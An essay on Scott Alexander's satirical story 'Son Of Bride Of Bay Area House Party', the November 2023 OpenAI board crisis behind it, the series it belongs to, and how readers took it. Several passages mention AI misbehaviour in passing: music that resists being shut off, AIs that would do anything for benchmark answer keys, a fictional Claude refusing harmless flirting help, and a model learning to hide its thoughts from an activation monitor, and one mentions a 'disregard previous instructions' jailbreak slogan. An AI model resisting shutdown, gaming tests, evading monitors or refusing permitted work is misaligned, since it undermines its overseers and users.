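# Scott Alexander's "Son Of Bride Of Bay Area House Party"

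## The story, its date and the OpenAI crisis behind it

"Son Of Bride Of Bay Area House Party" is a short comic story that the American blogger Scott Alexander published in December 2023 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. It is the fifth in a series of satires set at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area. The narrator is an unnamed "you" who cannot get away from talk about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company had taken him back within days.

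Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes under a pen name. His blog Astral Codex Ten, which runs on the newsletter platform Substack, succeeded Slate Star Codex and covers subjects ranging from schizophrenia genetics to charity to AI. He writes about the people in his satires largely as an insider. Many of them are rationalists, members of a community centred on the Bay Area and the forum LessWrong that studies how to reason better and has long worried about AI. The same month as the story, Alexander wrote about Lantern Bioworks, a startup with a genetically modified bacterium meant to end tooth decay. He had to disclose that the company was mostly rationalists, that some were his friends and that his wife had consulted for it, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, the blog's official audio version.

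He is also a defender of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. On 30 November 2023, he argued that the movement needs its average member, who donates a little each year and joins in online discussion. Such people support everyone else, he wrote, and "occasionally make good comments." Scene Wiki's *Publications* reproduces the passage.

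One of effective altruism's causes is AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Alexander takes this risk seriously. In October 2023 he covered a debate about whether to pause AI development. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023) summary, everyone in the debate thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree that a pause was a good idea. The opposing movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc), wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. Some of its adherents say they have no particular attachment to biological humans. In January 2024 Alexander wrote that he had once thought the gap in values between e/acc and effective altruism was unbridgeable, but that he could imagine stories that would put him on either side.

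Alexander has closer connections to OpenAI than most satirists do. When the New York Times published an article that revealed his real name, Altman was one of two people it quoted in his defence. Alexander wrote in a 2024 post that he remained grateful. Scene Wiki's *Altman*, a collection of passages from the blog, preserves the post. According to a reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, once emailed Elon Musk to rebut an article of Alexander's. Sutskever argued that the company should share less of its science as it got closer to building advanced AI. Musk replied "Yup", which later became a point of contention in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

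### The date

The story dates from no later than 18 December 2023, when the Astral Codex Ten Podcast released a 14-minute audio version, though readers often date it to 2024. It is also absent from Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2024), the blog's index of that year's posts.

The earliest date is about 8 December, because the first line places the story three weeks after Altman's firing on 17 November. The text probably went up some days before the audio. The podcast released recordings of at least three posts on 18 December, apparently to clear a backlog, and had released Alexander's 4 December prediction-market column only on the 13th. The story was therefore published between about 8 and 18 December 2023, but the exact day is uncertain.

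### The OpenAI board crisis

The jokes depend on how OpenAI worked. Altman, Musk and others founded it in late 2015 as a nonprofit counterweight to Google. Its charter committed it to ensuring that advanced AI would not "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power", as Fortune (2023) recounted. Building large AI models cost far more than donors could give, so OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and took in investors, chiefly Microsoft. The nonprofit's board stayed in control, so on paper a handful of directors with a duty to humanity could overrule investors who had put billions of dollars into the company.

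The anonymous website *What's Sam's fault, man?* lists the six members of OpenAI's board in November 2023. Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, worked at OpenAI. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the academic Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November the board fired Altman. It said in a statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors and that they had lost confidence in him, but it gave no example. Brockman quit the same day.

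By Monday the company was close to collapse. *A tale of two camps* (Goudarzi, 2023) reported that Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming site Twitch, had become the second interim chief executive since Friday. Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research unit, according to a CJR (2023) recap that compared the affair to the television satire *Silicon Valley*. Employees were signing a letter that threatened mass resignation unless the two men came back. More than 95 percent had signed by mid-afternoon, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. The signers included Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman three days before.

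The two sides reached an agreement in principle overnight into Wednesday 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive under a new initial board made up of former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor, economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director behind the firing to keep a seat. That Friday, Fortune reported that Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, had said it was time to "forgive, forget and move on".

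### The opening of the story

Nobody in Alexander's story has moved on from the OpenAI crisis. The discussion below covers only the opening paragraph, which sets out the premise and sends the narrator to the party.

In that paragraph, strangers keep asking the narrator about OpenAI. The first is an Uber driver on the way to the airport, followed by people on the street while the narrator walks the dog, a police officer writing a ticket, and a robber ransacking the narrator's apartment at gunpoint. The encounters get worse, but the tone of the questions stays the same, so what starts as ordinary small talk with a driver ends with a gunman giving his view on Microsoft's negotiating tactics. The questions also get more specialised. The police officer asks about the private motives of a director whom few people outside the technology industry could have named a month earlier.

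The driver asks, "What did Ilya see?" Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's most prominent scientist, and since July 2023 he had helped lead Superalignment, a project on keeping very powerful AI under control. When he turned against the chief executive, Sam Altman, people guessed that he had seen something alarming in the laboratory. Altman had encouraged such guesses on 16 November, the day before the firing, by saying that he had been in the room for a major advance within the last couple of weeks. No concrete evidence of a secret breakthrough behind the firing came out at the time.

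Later testimony points to office politics. In December 2025 Alexander summarised what had emerged from Musk's lawsuit, in a passage that Scene Wiki's *People* reproduces. Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, may have led the effort and won over the rest of the board. They had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Sutskever called the board inexperienced and said that it had rushed the firing, and Murati changed sides once the move proved unpopular. In early December 2023, traders on prediction markets expected Sutskever to stay at OpenAI. He left in May 2024, after six months of public silence, and founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Alexander continued the joke about Sutskever's hidden knowledge in October 2025, with a mock reading of the Book of Revelation that casts Sutskever as the prophet Elijah.

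The people on the street ask, "What wasn't he consistently candid about?" The question reuses the board's own phrase, which sounds absurd from anyone but a lawyer. It was also the obvious question, since the board had accused Altman of something close to lying and then declined to say what about. After his return, Altman avoided the subject for a whole interview, according to the headline of PC Gamer's *Triumphant OpenAI CEO spends a whole interview dodging questions*. An investigation that ended in March 2024 found no wrongdoing, and Altman rejoined the board.

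In April 2025 Alexander told his readers that a new book had revealed most of what happened, and that the real reason for the firing was that Altman "wasn't consistently candid." He added, "Not sure what I expected." The remark, which Scene Wiki preserves, works as a late punchline to his own story. Alexander has also written that Altman had been trying to remove independent directors before they removed him, which would make the firing partly a fight over who controlled the board. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had threatened to take back equity from former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had known nothing about this, but Piper then found his signature on the documents. That episode came after the firing and cannot have caused it, but it made the board's vague complaint easier to believe.

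D'Angelo's "angle", the police officer's subject, is the most obscure of the four. People suspected him partly because Quora ran its own chatbot service, Poe, which gave him a possible commercial interest in OpenAI's troubles. An interview he gave Forbes that January gives some support to a simpler explanation. He said that he saw no outcome in which OpenAI became one of the five big technology companies, and that he hoped it would do more good for the world than another corporation of that size could. A director who believed that might well vote against a chief executive who was building such a corporation. In Alexander's summary of the testimony, Sutskever and Murati took the initiative, and D'Angelo was simply one of the directors they persuaded. It is less clear why he alone kept his seat. When Alexander later wrote about Altman's removal of the independent directors, he listed D'Angelo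 as a possible exception, with a question mark.

The robber asks whether "the Microsoft move" was "just a bluff", meaning the announcement that Altman and Brockman would go to work for Microsoft. Because of that announcement and the employees' letter, the board faced being left in control of a company with almost no staff. The threat could work whether or not Microsoft wanted to take on hundreds of OpenAI employees, as long as the directors thought it might. Altman returned to his old job within two days and Microsoft never had to follow through, so what happened doesn't show whether it was bluffing. Part of the joke is that the person asking whether a threat was sincere is an armed robber, who makes threats himself.

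Only the first of the four questions has much to do with AI. The others are about who was hiding what and who was manipulating whom. Nobody asks whether the technology is safe or who should control it, although the board existed to worry about those questions. The first target of the satire is therefore gossip, and the people most given to this gossip were Alexander and his readers. His prediction-market column of early December led with a market about why the board had fired Altman. The market was on Manifold, a site where users bet play money, and traders had put about 1.7 million units of the site's currency into it. Its chart had swung so wildly that people shared it as a joke. Alexander concluded that it is hard to design prediction markets for "why" questions, a remark Scene Wiki also preserves. In the story, which appeared a week or two later, a policeman and an armed robber ask questions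 of this kind.

The opening does not single out AI startups or mock the belief that AI is dangerous. It does not name rationalists or effective altruists either, though anyone who knew the blog would have recognised their conversation in what the driver and the robber say. The narrator, desperate to get away from it all "just for one moment", then goes "against your better judgment" to another Bay Area house party, where some of the other guests might well have signed the letter.

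## The ten stories of the series and where this one stands

"Son Of Bride Of Bay Area House Party" is one of ten stories in a series that Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten between 2022 and August 2026. Their order is certain because the later stories open with numbered links to the earlier ones. The notes to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *SOTA On Bay Area House Party* (2026) list these links. Several of the dates below are estimates based on the order of posts in Scene Wiki's *Bay Area* and on events that the guests mention.

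1. "Every Bay Area House Party", 2022. A guest mentions the Future Fund, a charity financed by the crypto exchange FTX, as a going concern, so the story predates FTX's collapse that November.
2. "Another Bay Area House Party", autumn 2022, also before the collapse.
3. "Even More Bay Area House Party", about January 2023.
4. "Bride Of Bay Area House Party", later in 2023.
5. "Son Of Bride Of Bay Area House Party", December 2023.
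6. "Ye Olde Bay Area House Party", early 2024.
7. "Press Any Key For Bay Area House Party", July or August 2025. The chatbot Grok 4, which came out that July, appears in it.
8. "Sources Say Bay Area House Party", about the end of September 2025. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast released the audio on 5 October.
9. "SOTA On Bay Area House Party", 13 January 2026. "SOTA" is short for "state of the art".
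10. "The Foothills Of Bay Area House Party", August 2026, the latest one known.

Alexander published the first six stories within about two years, then no more for roughly a year and a half, until "Press Any Key".

### The form the stories share

The narrator is always "you", someone who is bad at small talk and worse at flirting. "Every" starts with "You walk in" and gives no reason for going. The narrator is first reluctant to go in "Another", recalling Pascal's remark that all human evil comes from an inability to sit alone in a room, then going out anyway because the Devil is holding a stick marked "FOMO" (fear of missing out). In "Even More" the narrator dreams of finding a partner and a few close friends and never leaving the house again. The fifth story has a variation on this reluctance, with a narrator who goes to a party to escape a topic of conversation. But in "Press Any Key"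 the narrator arrives whistling.

Once inside, the narrator drifts from group to group, and nearly everyone has a company or a theory to explain. The same people return in later stories with new ones. Bob and Ramchandra, who work in finance, meet in the first story. In the second, they teach bankers to discuss business in rap, because a new California law makes it harder to use rap lyrics as evidence of a crime. By "Bride Of", they have sold a company to Substack, where readers will soon be able to buy an "antisubscription" that cancels out someone else's payment to a writer they hate. In "SOTA", they have a settlement with the financial regulator and aren't allowed to say what it was about. The investor Peter Thiel pays for many of the early schemes. In the first story, he funds a philosopher who imitates pilot whales by lying on beaches until nearly dead of thirst.

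Bob's pitch in "Every" shows how these schemes work. He has left Google to sell war insurance, which pays out if a war starts. The narrator immediately sees that a war would make every customer claim on the same day. Ordinary insurance works because houses mostly burn down one at a time, so many premiums can cover a few claims. Bob's answer is to sell war insurance to businesses that suffer in a war, such as tourist attractions, and the same amount of peace insurance to military contractors, who suffer when there isn't one.

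The arithmetic is sound. Suppose the chance of war is 10 percent and each side buys $100 million of cover. The fair price is $10 million for the war policies and $90 million for the peace policies. If Bob adds $1 million to each, he collects $102 million, pays out $100 million whether or not war comes, and keeps $2 million. A bookmaker makes money in the same way when he would owe the same amount whichever team won.

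When the narrator asks how business is going, Bob says that Ayatollah Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, has just bought a ten-billion-dollar policy. Insurance works only if customers can't cause the insured event, or would lose more than they gain from it, but Khamenei could start a war. If he bought the war version, Bob has offered him ten billion dollars to do so. If he bought the peace version, Bob may have helped the Middle East by giving him a reason to avoid war. The narrator asks which it was, but Bob can't say because of a confidentiality agreement.

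Alexander has Bob solve the problem a finance student would raise but miss the one anybody else would. Many later pitches follow this pattern, and some include actual calculations. In "Sources Say", Bob connects people who want someone killed with hitmen, using witches as intermediaries because it is legal to hire a witch to curse someone. The witches worry that evil returns to them sevenfold. Bob replies that a sevenfold increase over forty years is only 5 percent a year, while the stock market has earned 7 percent above inflation. He is right about the rate, and at 7 percent the witch's fee would grow about fifteenfold over the same period. His argument fails only because she can't pay off bad karma with money.

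The narrator's objections are usually correct but almost never help. Sometimes the guest turns them into a sales opportunity. In "Even More", Bob and Ramchandra sell "antistocks", certificates that oblige the holder to pay a company's dividends instead of receiving them. When the narrator says this sounds like a terrible idea, Ramchandra is delighted and offers antistock in the pair's own startup, which should be a bargain for anyone who expects the startup to fail.

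Alexander often ends a story by putting to use a scheme from earlier in the evening. "Another" closes with a service that sends a plane trailing a rope to lift customers out of awkward conversations within ten minutes. The narrator, who has wanted to leave since arriving, decides that its founder is the future billionaire. "Even More" combines two schemes in its ending. A guest named Vinaya organises innovation conferences as a secret socialist plot to waste billionaires' time. She neutralises a man with a revolting plan for immortality by inviting him to speak at one, and the narrator goes home planning to buy antistock in the other speakers' companies.

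### How much of each story is about AI

"Every" contains only one joke about AI. The music gets louder whenever someone tries to have it turned down, and the narrator concludes that it has learned to resist being shut off and wishes people had listened to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who has warned for decades that an advanced AI might do this. A guest who studies catastrophic threats to humanity worries instead about the return of horse-riding nomads from the Eurasian steppe.

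In "Another", which came out shortly before ChatGPT, one guest, whose name is probably Michael or David, has founded an AI company. He has trained a language model on myths from every culture so that it can produce a new one on any subject, including lunch. He reasons that myths give life meaning, so more myths should give it more. The story makes fun of that inference and takes the technology for granted. As a sample, the founder tells the narrator how Jesus crossed the Fiery Forest after the Minotaur kidnapped his daughter. Anyone with a current chatbot could produce such myths in bulk. When the founder reappears almost four years later in "The Foothills", he says that the business failed because people were attached to the old myths, and that he is now designing a cruise based on the *Odyssey*.

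The "AI Circle" is in the corner of the room. Every party must have one, along with groups of effective altruists and urban planners. Its members wear OpenAI T-shirts and ask what humans will do when machines can reason better than they can. One man isn't worried. He says most people already contribute nothing to science and are happy making up conspiracy theories.

The AI Circle returns in "Even More" with a more technical conversation about how to make AIs happy. A woman in an Anthropic shirt proposes adding 999,999 to the reward an AI receives at every moment. Every option would gain the same amount, so the AI would rank them as before and behave the same way, but blissfully. Someone objects that people get used to good fortune and feel only the changes, so she suggests a baseline that doubles every day. Another guest fears that after a few thousand years, storing the number would take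 all the matter within reach. Unlike most objections in the series, this one is weaker than the plan, because a number that doubles daily needs only one more binary digit each day and would fit in a file of about 140 kilobytes after three thousand years. A second Anthropic employee objects more convincingly that modern AIs get rewards during training and may feel nothing of the kind afterwards.

The amount of AI in the stories doesn't rise steadily from there. "Bride Of" has almost none. The narrator avoids e/acc parties because the hosts "don't know when to stop", and the rest is about housing, dating and a machine that acknowledges Native American land every thirty seconds. The lines from "Ye Olde" that readers quoted in the Astral Codex Ten comments are about tunnels, farmland and a T-shirt for the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The nearest they come to AI is an argument about whether technology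 generally makes the world better. "Sources Say", published when AI was constantly in the news, is mainly about journalists looking for the right-wing writer Curtis Yarvin and the men who pretend to know him to get dates. One guest's T-shirt borrows the "disregard previous instructions" formula that people use to trick chatbots.

"Press Any Key" came in between, and in it AI becomes the main subject of the plot. Alexander wrote it during Meta's recruitment drive of summer 2025, when Altman said that Meta had offered his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. In the story, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, staggers about San Francisco at night like a drug addict. He grabs the narrator by the wrist and offers him five million dollars to build superintelligence. When the narrator admits to knowing nothing about AI, Zuckerberg offers him fifty million to learn. Then Zuckerberg begs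 for a GPU, the type of chip that AI runs on, though he already has 600,000.

The party is nearly empty. Zuckerberg has paid the guests a million dollars each to go home and label data, and has offered the host's girlfriend fifty million to leave him for a Meta researcher. Only the effective altruists remain, because they refuse to work for a company that makes AI more powerful. The other long joke is a wheelchair for paralysed people that presents the world as a text adventure game, with a language model describing the options. The narrator tries to flirt with a woman through it, but Claude declines because this might objectify her. The narrator switches to Grok, which looks up Elon Musk's opinion on flirting and then asks her to sign a non-disclosure agreement and have children by IVF. At the end, Zuckerberg smashes the wheelchair to get the last GPU in the city.

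"SOTA" goes further by having an AI throw the party. Developers compare AI models using standard tests called benchmarks, and the newest in the story is PartyBench, which grades a model on its ability to host. The only model that invites the narrator is a feeble one named haiku-3.8-open-mini-nonthinking, which serves rubbing alcohol and tiny cups of rocks. The guests have time to come because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is doing their jobs. One founder has replaced her employees with seventy-four copies of it, and herself with another copy that fires the others.

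The most carefully built pitch in "SOTA" comes from Adeline, who is building data centres inside Minecraft. Someone did build a small language model there out of the game's own circuits. Adeline argues that one gaming computer can simulate a continent with room for thousands of data centres, which would save an enormous amount on chips. The narrator explains that every computation still has to happen on a real machine. Simulating the circuits would take more work than running the program directly, because the computer would also have to simulate the monsters and the weather. Adeline more or less accepts this, but her valuation supports a loop of investments among Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle and others, so the world economy would crash if anyone found out. Bob's scheme in 2022 needed an answer to the narrator's first objection, but Adeline's continues without one because the money is already committed.

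One commenter on Astral Codex Ten wrote that "SOTA" was the first story with several jokes they had to look up. Readers of "Another" needed only a rough idea of what a language model was, while readers of "SOTA" need to be familiar with benchmarks, coding agents and how chip companies finance their customers.

"The Foothills" has less AI in it and is more frightening. A sign on the door reads "NO BENCHMARK ANSWER KEYS IN THIS BUILDING", like the notices San Francisco drivers once left in their cars to tell thieves there was nothing to steal. Guests must put their phones in a foil-lined box that blocks signals. When one asks why, the host wonders how she could have missed the news and suggests that she get drunk before hearing it. Alexander never tells the reader what the news was. Most of the later conversations are about other things, though one man has started talking like a chatbot because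 human raters chose that style, and he now has dates almost every night. As the narrator leaves, Vinaya takes a phone from the box and says into it that a particularly loathsome guest has an answer key. The lights go out, and screams come from the house. Alexander doesn't explain why, but AIs are probably listening through the phones and will do anything for the answers to their own tests.

### What sets the fifth story apart

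"Son Of Bride Of", the fifth story, is the first in which the narrator goes to the party because of one recent event. None of the four earlier stories begins with a news event, in AI or in anything else, though news does turn up in their jokes. In "Even More", a guest wears an FTX Risk Management Department shirt, and Bob and Ramchandra have had to change business because of the FTX collapse, but the opening is about the narrator's social life.

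The story doesn't seem to have kept this up throughout. Scene Wiki's *The Boring Company* reproduces a pitch that almost certainly comes from later in the same story, since its date range fits and a guest in "Ye Olde" has to explain why the scheme failed. A founder has noticed that Musk's tunnelling company has dug only two miles in five years. He has also read that prehistoric giant ground sloths dug long burrows in Brazil, some of them half a mile long. He reasons that if one sloth digs half a mile a year, three sloths would dig three miles in two years and beat Musk. By "Ye Olde", judging from the lines that readers quoted on Astral Codex Ten, he has his sloths, but they are lazy. The pitch uses the same kind of reasoning as Bob's war insurance, but doesn't involve AI.

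Later stories only partly follow the fifth. "Press Any Key" also opens with AI news, but that news is Meta's hiring campaign, which lasted for months, and the story stays closer to its subject, from Zuckerberg's first appearance to his last. "The Foothills" is the closest match if its answer-key scare refers to a real incident, which Alexander leaves open. "SOTA" starts from a general trend of new models beating the tests people set for them. "Sources Say" returns to dating and the media.

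The stories differ in what AI does. In the fifth, at least in the opening, it does nothing. People talk about a company, and the story would work almost as well if the company made cars. In "Press Any Key" the hunt for AI staff empties the party, in "SOTA" an AI hosts it, and in "The Foothills" a few words near a phone can destroy the party.

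## How readers in AI circles have taken the satire

Hardly any comments on "Son Of Bride Of Bay Area House Party" have surfaced from December 2023, whether in newsletters, on forums or from the blog's own readers. The best clue to what people remembered is in the comments on the next story, "Ye Olde Bay Area House Party", from a few months later. Readers there quoted the lines about the lazy sloths and the founder's backup plan to hire the people who dug Hamas's tunnels under Gaza. Nobody mentioned OpenAI's board. These comments are weak evidence, since the new story had just reminded readers of the sloths.

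Readers have said much more about the rest of the series, mostly in the comments on the second, sixth, seventh, eighth and ninth stories. Those reactions don't show what they thought of the fifth story. Someone who laughed at Mark Zuckerberg begging for chips in 2025, for example, wasn't judging the OpenAI jokes of 2023.

### Friendly comedy, social decline and a mean streak

Most commenters like the stories, and many recognise themselves or their friends. An AI founder in San Francisco who often ends up at such parties wrote under "Press Any Key" that "the line between satire and reality is truly thin here." A reader of "Ye Olde" who doesn't like parties still saw themselves in all the guests, and another claimed to have been at the party in the story. Someone described "Sources Say" as "a love letter to the terminally online". The case for this friendly reading is that such precise jokes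 need both an author and readers who have sat through these conversations.

Other readers take the series as a record of how the technology scene is changing, mostly for the worse. A commenter on "Press Any Key" thought the parties were "getting more dystopian with every iteration", and someone replied that it had been a weird couple of years. A reader of "SOTA" told Alexander he had become "the best chronicler of social decline in the tech community". The order of the stories gives this view some support. Bob left Google in 2022 to sell insurance, while a founder in 2026 has replaced her staff and herself with software. But the reader of "SOTA" also said that the stories saved them from having to go back to the Bay Area, so they can't check the satire against the place.

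A commenter on "Sources Say" found it "particularly spicy" and enjoyed seeing "Scott's mean streak peek through" his usual mild-mannered reviews and essays. Astral Codex Ten readers got the word "curtfishing" from that story, where men use Curtis Yarvin's name to get dates with journalists, a joke that insults both the men and the journalists.

"The Foothills", the latest story on Astral Codex Ten, is harsher. One guest runs Epstart, a recruiting firm for people named in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and recommends them as employees who are good at not noticing exploitation. Another guest makes deepfake pornography and wants engineers who are "blind to the ethical implications of their actions". The narrator, who is the sane character in most of the earlier stories, is briefly tempted here to introduce the two men for a referral bonus, but decides against it.

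Readers outside the scene often say they miss many of the references but enjoy the stories anyway. One fan of "Press Any Key" understood perhaps half of them and expected never to attend such a party. A stay-at-home mother in "extreme flyover country" wrote under "SOTA" that her friends had never heard of any of this: "I don't need to know any of it. Why do I?" A man in Appalachia wondered how many layers of context his acquaintances would need to understand "if anyone builds it, everyone diets", a pun on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. One reader listed ten things to look up, starting with "SOTA", and another suggested a website to explain the jokes.

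All these comments come from people who chose to read a long comic story and then write about it, so they show that each view has supporters, but not how many. People who found a story tiresome had little reason to comment, though a few did. One wrote "I wish this was funny" under "Ye Olde", and another found "SOTA" too glib and depressing.

### A party, and stories about the party

In summer 2023, before the fifth story existed, Ricki Heicklen, one of the people in the group Alexander satirizes, threw a Bay Area party based on the first one. In *Contra Ngo et al. "Every 'Every Bay Area House Party' Bay Area House Party"*, Heicklen (2024) cited a Manifold market for the attendance of 60. She borrowed her friend Jeffrey Ladish's house, which she wrote already looked like a parody of the house in the stories.

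Guests wore tags with their job titles and their LessWrong karma, the score forum users earn from each other's votes. Philip Parker, one of the cohosts, came as a washed-up pilot whale, a reference to the philosopher in the first story who lies on beaches. Much of the rest drew on the community's existing jokes. Hundreds of paperclips surrounded contracts for "paperclip futures", alluding to the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

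Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who attended the party, posted a story based on it on LessWrong on 16 February 2024. Like Alexander, he addresses the narrator as "you" and sends him from one awkward group to the next. The narrator trades another guest's soul for three trillion paperclips, due in a few decades. A commenter concluded that, at a reasonable discount rate, this was a better deal than a handful of paperclips now. The narrator also wears an amulet that reads "Allergic to Talking About AI". This resembles the premise of Alexander's fifth story, published two months before Ngo's, but the party took place before the OpenAI crisis, so the amulet may be unrelated.

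Heicklen published her own account six days later because she had heard that some people doubted the party had happened. She confirmed most of Ngo's story, with mock corrections. At the start of the evening, each guest had received a certificate for an equal share of whatever good the party did. The only effect she could trace was Ngo's post, so she reckoned that each guest now owed a few minutes of alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

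Dave Kasten's *Every Bay Area "Walled Compound"*, probably from 2024, is set at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley where rationalists often meet. Kasten thanks Alexander, Ngo, Heicklen and Emma Liddell. He keeps Alexander's second-person narration and string of odd encounters but replaces the startup pitches with puns, including two on Milton's line about reigning in hell. His characters are gentler than Alexander's. When the narrator jokes about filling in a government survey with made-up answers, a polling expert is horrified.

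The Berlin musical has a looser connection, since its makers claimed to share Alexander's style but not to have borrowed his plots or characters. They advertised the show, *Out of This Box*, in the comments on "Press Any Key" in 2025, telling fans of the series that they would soon perform "a whole musical in this style". The first public performances were planned for that September. The makers had already tried out a version at a 2024 effective altruism conference in Berlin, and shown it at several others and at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They wanted to introduce the public to AI safety and get people in technology to take the ethics of their work seriously, and they made the show funny so that it would spread.

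### How close the jokes come to real companies

*Every ACX LW House Party* is a lightly fictionalised account of a weekend that Alexander's readers held in Munich in March 2026. One guest does an impression of the series by asking a stranger about his AI startup. The stranger says it is going well and he hopes to close a funding round. When someone explains that the question was a joke from a blog, the stranger replies that he does have an AI startup.

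Readers have found other real counterparts to the satire. In "Another", bankers talk business in rap to keep their words out of court. One commenter pointed out that a real messaging service offers companies something similar. It keeps no readable copies of their messages, so investigators have to negotiate with the company's own lawyers instead of turning to a third party that wants no trouble.

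Another commenter looked up the California law and found that rapping wouldn't help. The law still allows lyrics as evidence, but tells judges to give them little weight as literal truth unless the artist wrote them close to the time of the crime, they resemble the crime, or they contain details the public didn't know. A banker who raps about a crooked deal while making it could meet all three conditions. A third reader was already trying to build the story's myth generator for real, starting with Slavic fairy tales.

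Some of these identifications are guesses. Readers suggested an Agatha Christie novel, a comic thriller about a hitman, and an article in the online magazine *Jezebel* as sources for the scheme in "Sources Say" that uses witches to hide contract killings. *Jezebel* had paid witches on the craft marketplace Etsy to curse the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and published the article shortly before his assassination. The article fits best because the story mentions a high-profile case and a widely read online magazine, but the real witches only sold curses, and Alexander added the hitman.

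One reader made an arithmetic mistake when comparing a land-rental pitch in "Ye Olde" with the average rent for irrigated Californian cropland, which was $486 an acre in 2023. The reader calculated that the pitch's ten cents per square foot came to $435.60 an acre, slightly below the market rent. The correct figure is $4,356 an acre, about nine times the cropland rent.

The jokes about AI companies are closer to reality. In "Press Any Key", Zuckerberg offers at most $50 million. A reader asked whether Meta had really offered a candidate $1.25 billion over four years. Whether or not it was true, the rumoured offer was twenty-five times as large as the one Alexander invented.

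The same story contains a fair description of a real safety method. A guest explains that you can prompt an AI to think about misbehaviour in many ways, see which parts of its network respond every time, and then monitor those parts for signs that it is plotting. A commenter asked if this was representation engineering, a line of research, and Alexander said he thought so. Others then discussed a known problem with the idea. If developers also train the AI to avoid setting off the monitor, it may learn to hide its thoughts and keep misbehaving.

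In "SOTA", the founder who replaced her staff reports that profits are up 20 percent, according to her accountant's Claude Code. A reader recalled a Twitter conversation about someone who had set up five Claude programmers and a Claude manager. The answer to whether it had worked was "No, but it gives you such a feeling of power!" Another commenter announced that Anthropic's system now unofficially supported haiku-3.8-open-mini-nonthinking, the story's weakest party host. One reader couldn't find it, and another guessed that the announcement was a joke or that a fan at Anthropic had given an existing model that name.

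The people in the stories may be less realistic than the companies. In *LessOnline 2026*, an account of a rationalist gathering at Lighthaven, nomagicpill wrote that the crowd "never comes across as humbly bragging" in the way the series describes. To nomagicpill, they seemed passionate, and confident about their risky careers. The narrator of the Munich story makes a similar discovery. When a guest suggests using short videos as a way into meditation, the narrator waits for the pitch to collapse, as pitches do in Alexander's stories, but it doesn't because the guest isn't selling anything.

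Both writers enjoyed themselves, and neither describes a San Francisco house party. But nomagicpill, like the narrator of the fifth story, found conversations about AI inescapable. At LessOnline, they were never more than five feet away. Alexander's narrator finds this unbearable, while nomagicpill thought it was as it should be.

### Whether affection blunts the criticism

A critic could use Heicklen's party to argue that Alexander's self-mockery excuses the scene or flatters it, though none seems to have done so. One guest, an Orthodox rabbi, had never heard of rationalists or effective altruism, and people crowded round to explain. He gathered that they were expected to give a tenth of their income to charity, made pilgrimages to conferences, and believed that a superhuman power would bring either total destruction or universal peace. When he said that it "sounds a little like a cult,"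 several people excitedly shouted "Yes!!" Heicklen called it her favourite part of the night.

People Alexander teases by name can be just as pleased. In "SOTA", a guest checks that Andy Masley isn't in the room before saying that data centres waste water, because Masley, a writer, often corrects people online about that subject. According to a commenter, Masley posted that he was delighted to appear.

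Another reader was grateful for the story's spoof book title, *Regardless Of Whether Or Not Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Joking aside, they wrote, it "might have done more to reduce my AGI-doom-anxiety than anything else" they had read online lately. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most of what people can. Alexander thinks the danger is real, so he may not have meant the title to reassure anyone.

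The software engineer Ian Duncan views the same community without the affection. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), he accuses it of having incubated "salvation stories, abusive experiments, race science, and an affection for autocracy". He thinks this history matters because people who came out of the community now ask for the public's trust on AI.

Alexander's comedy sometimes covers similar ground. In "The Foothills", a guest looking for spiritual guidance keeps getting involved with investment firms by mistake. He mentions Leverage Research, a real Bay Area organisation, as an obvious hedge fund to avoid, and the narrator corrects him: "that one was a spiritual self-help cult." The accusation is explicit, but the conversation moves on to a man who has left for Idaho, and nobody asks what happened to the group's members.

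Alexander has not replied to the charge of flattery, since nobody seems to have put it to him. He gave his general answer to critics of rationalists before the series began, in *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* (2017), which argues that rationalists hear the standard criticisms all the time and, if anything, over-react to them. In it he imagines an improv actor playing an annoying critic who has read nothing about rationality and explains that nobody is perfectly rational. The essay is a good answer to people who think rationalists have never considered their own faults, but a weaker one to those who think rationalists have joked about their faults and carried on as before.

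The comments aren't enough to settle the matter, because they show that people laughed but not what they did afterwards. The founder who thought the line between satire and reality was so thin thanked Alexander for the story but didn't mention changing anything because of it.

### Readers beyond the blog

The stories have found some readers outside Astral Codex Ten, mostly other people who read a lot online. A thread on the forum Scanalyst, *Scott Alexander—"Every Bay Area House Party"*, recommended the first story as "hilarious" and reprinted the opening. On another forum in 2026, a commenter described the writer Sam Kriss's half-joking account of the Burning Man festival as a mix of Alexander's series and *Fear and Loathing*, without explaining what the series was.

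Even among Alexander's followers, not everyone knows the stories. The Munich narrator guesses that half the guests on the first evening, who had given up a weekend to meet other readers of the blog, had read all nine that existed then. Alexander told a reader of "SOTA" that he was considering a book of the stories, which might find a new audience. A reader of "Ye Olde" thought the material would make a funny *Saturday Night Live* sketch "If the culture of the Bay Area was better known".
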